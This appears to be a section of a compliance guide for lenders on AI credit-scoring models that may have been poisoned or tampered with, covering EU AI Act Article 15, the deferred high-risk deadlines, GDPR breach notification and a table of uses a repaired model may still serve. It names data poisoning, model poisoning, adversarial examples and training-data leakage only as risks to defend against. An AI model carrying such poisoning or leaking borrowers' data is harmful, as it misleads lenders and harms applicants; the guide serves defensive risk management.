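The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Its main provision on compromised models is reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it up throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five things:

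- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which the article defines as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The article sets no minimum level for any of them, but it requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy, which a repair may change. It also mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, and a signed earlier version of the model could serve as a backup.

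These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. The National Law Review names credit assessment among those uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment clarifies a grace period for existing systems. A lender that replaces a compromised model after 2 December 2027 should check whether the replacement still qualifies for the grace period.

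Data protection law already applies. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. The assessment covers all means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A strong result from a membership test is evidence against anonymity, and the lender should then protect the model file as personal data, including the copy it kept as evidence.

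The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal-data breach as a security breach that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. Under Article 33, the lender must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, the lender must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high, with some exceptions. The UK's version of the GDPR sets the same 72-hour deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so a lender should check which rule is in force.

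Because the definition of a breach includes alteration, a saboteur who changes a real borrower's outcome from "repaid" to "defaulted" may have caused one even if nobody has learned anything about the borrower. Query logs showing someone repeatedly submitting one person's exact application would be a serious warning of disclosure, though a laboratory test that shows leakage doesn't prove disclosure happened. The lender can't wait for a full privacy audit, which could take 32 days on a large model, but Article 33 allows it to notify first and supply further details in stages.

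### Deciding what to trust the model for

A repaired model may be good enough for some uses but not others, so the lender can ask of each use how much harm one hidden failure could do, whether anyone would notice, and whether the lender could put it right. A forecast of total defaults across 50,000 loans hardly depends on a few manipulated records, and the lender can correct it with next year's figures. By contrast, an automatic refusal harms one person, who may never find out why, and a leak revealing that someone's data was used to train the model cannot be undone.

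The table applies to models that have passed every repeated test. The middle column covers a model with downloaded weights whose history cannot be known. The last column covers a model that someone is shown to have altered and that the lender could not retrain. Each permission lapses when anyone changes the data, code or weights.

| Use | Trusted weights and checked data | Checked data, unknown weights | Altered, then only fine-tuned or unlearned |
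|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting total defaults | Yes | Yes | Yes, alongside a simpler forecast |
| Approving small loans automatically | Yes | Yes, up to a fixed total loss | No |
| Approving applications from brokers | Yes, with limits on each broker | Only after a staff check | No |
| Refusing applicants automatically | Yes, with regular checks of the gap between groups | No, staff decide | No |
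| Showing outsiders exact probabilities | Only if leakage stays low in the poisoned trial | No | No |
| Answering customers with a chatbot trained on their letters | Yes, with limits on requests | No | No |
| Training other models from its weights or answers | Yes | No | No |
| Publishing the weights | Only if trained with a low ε | No | No |
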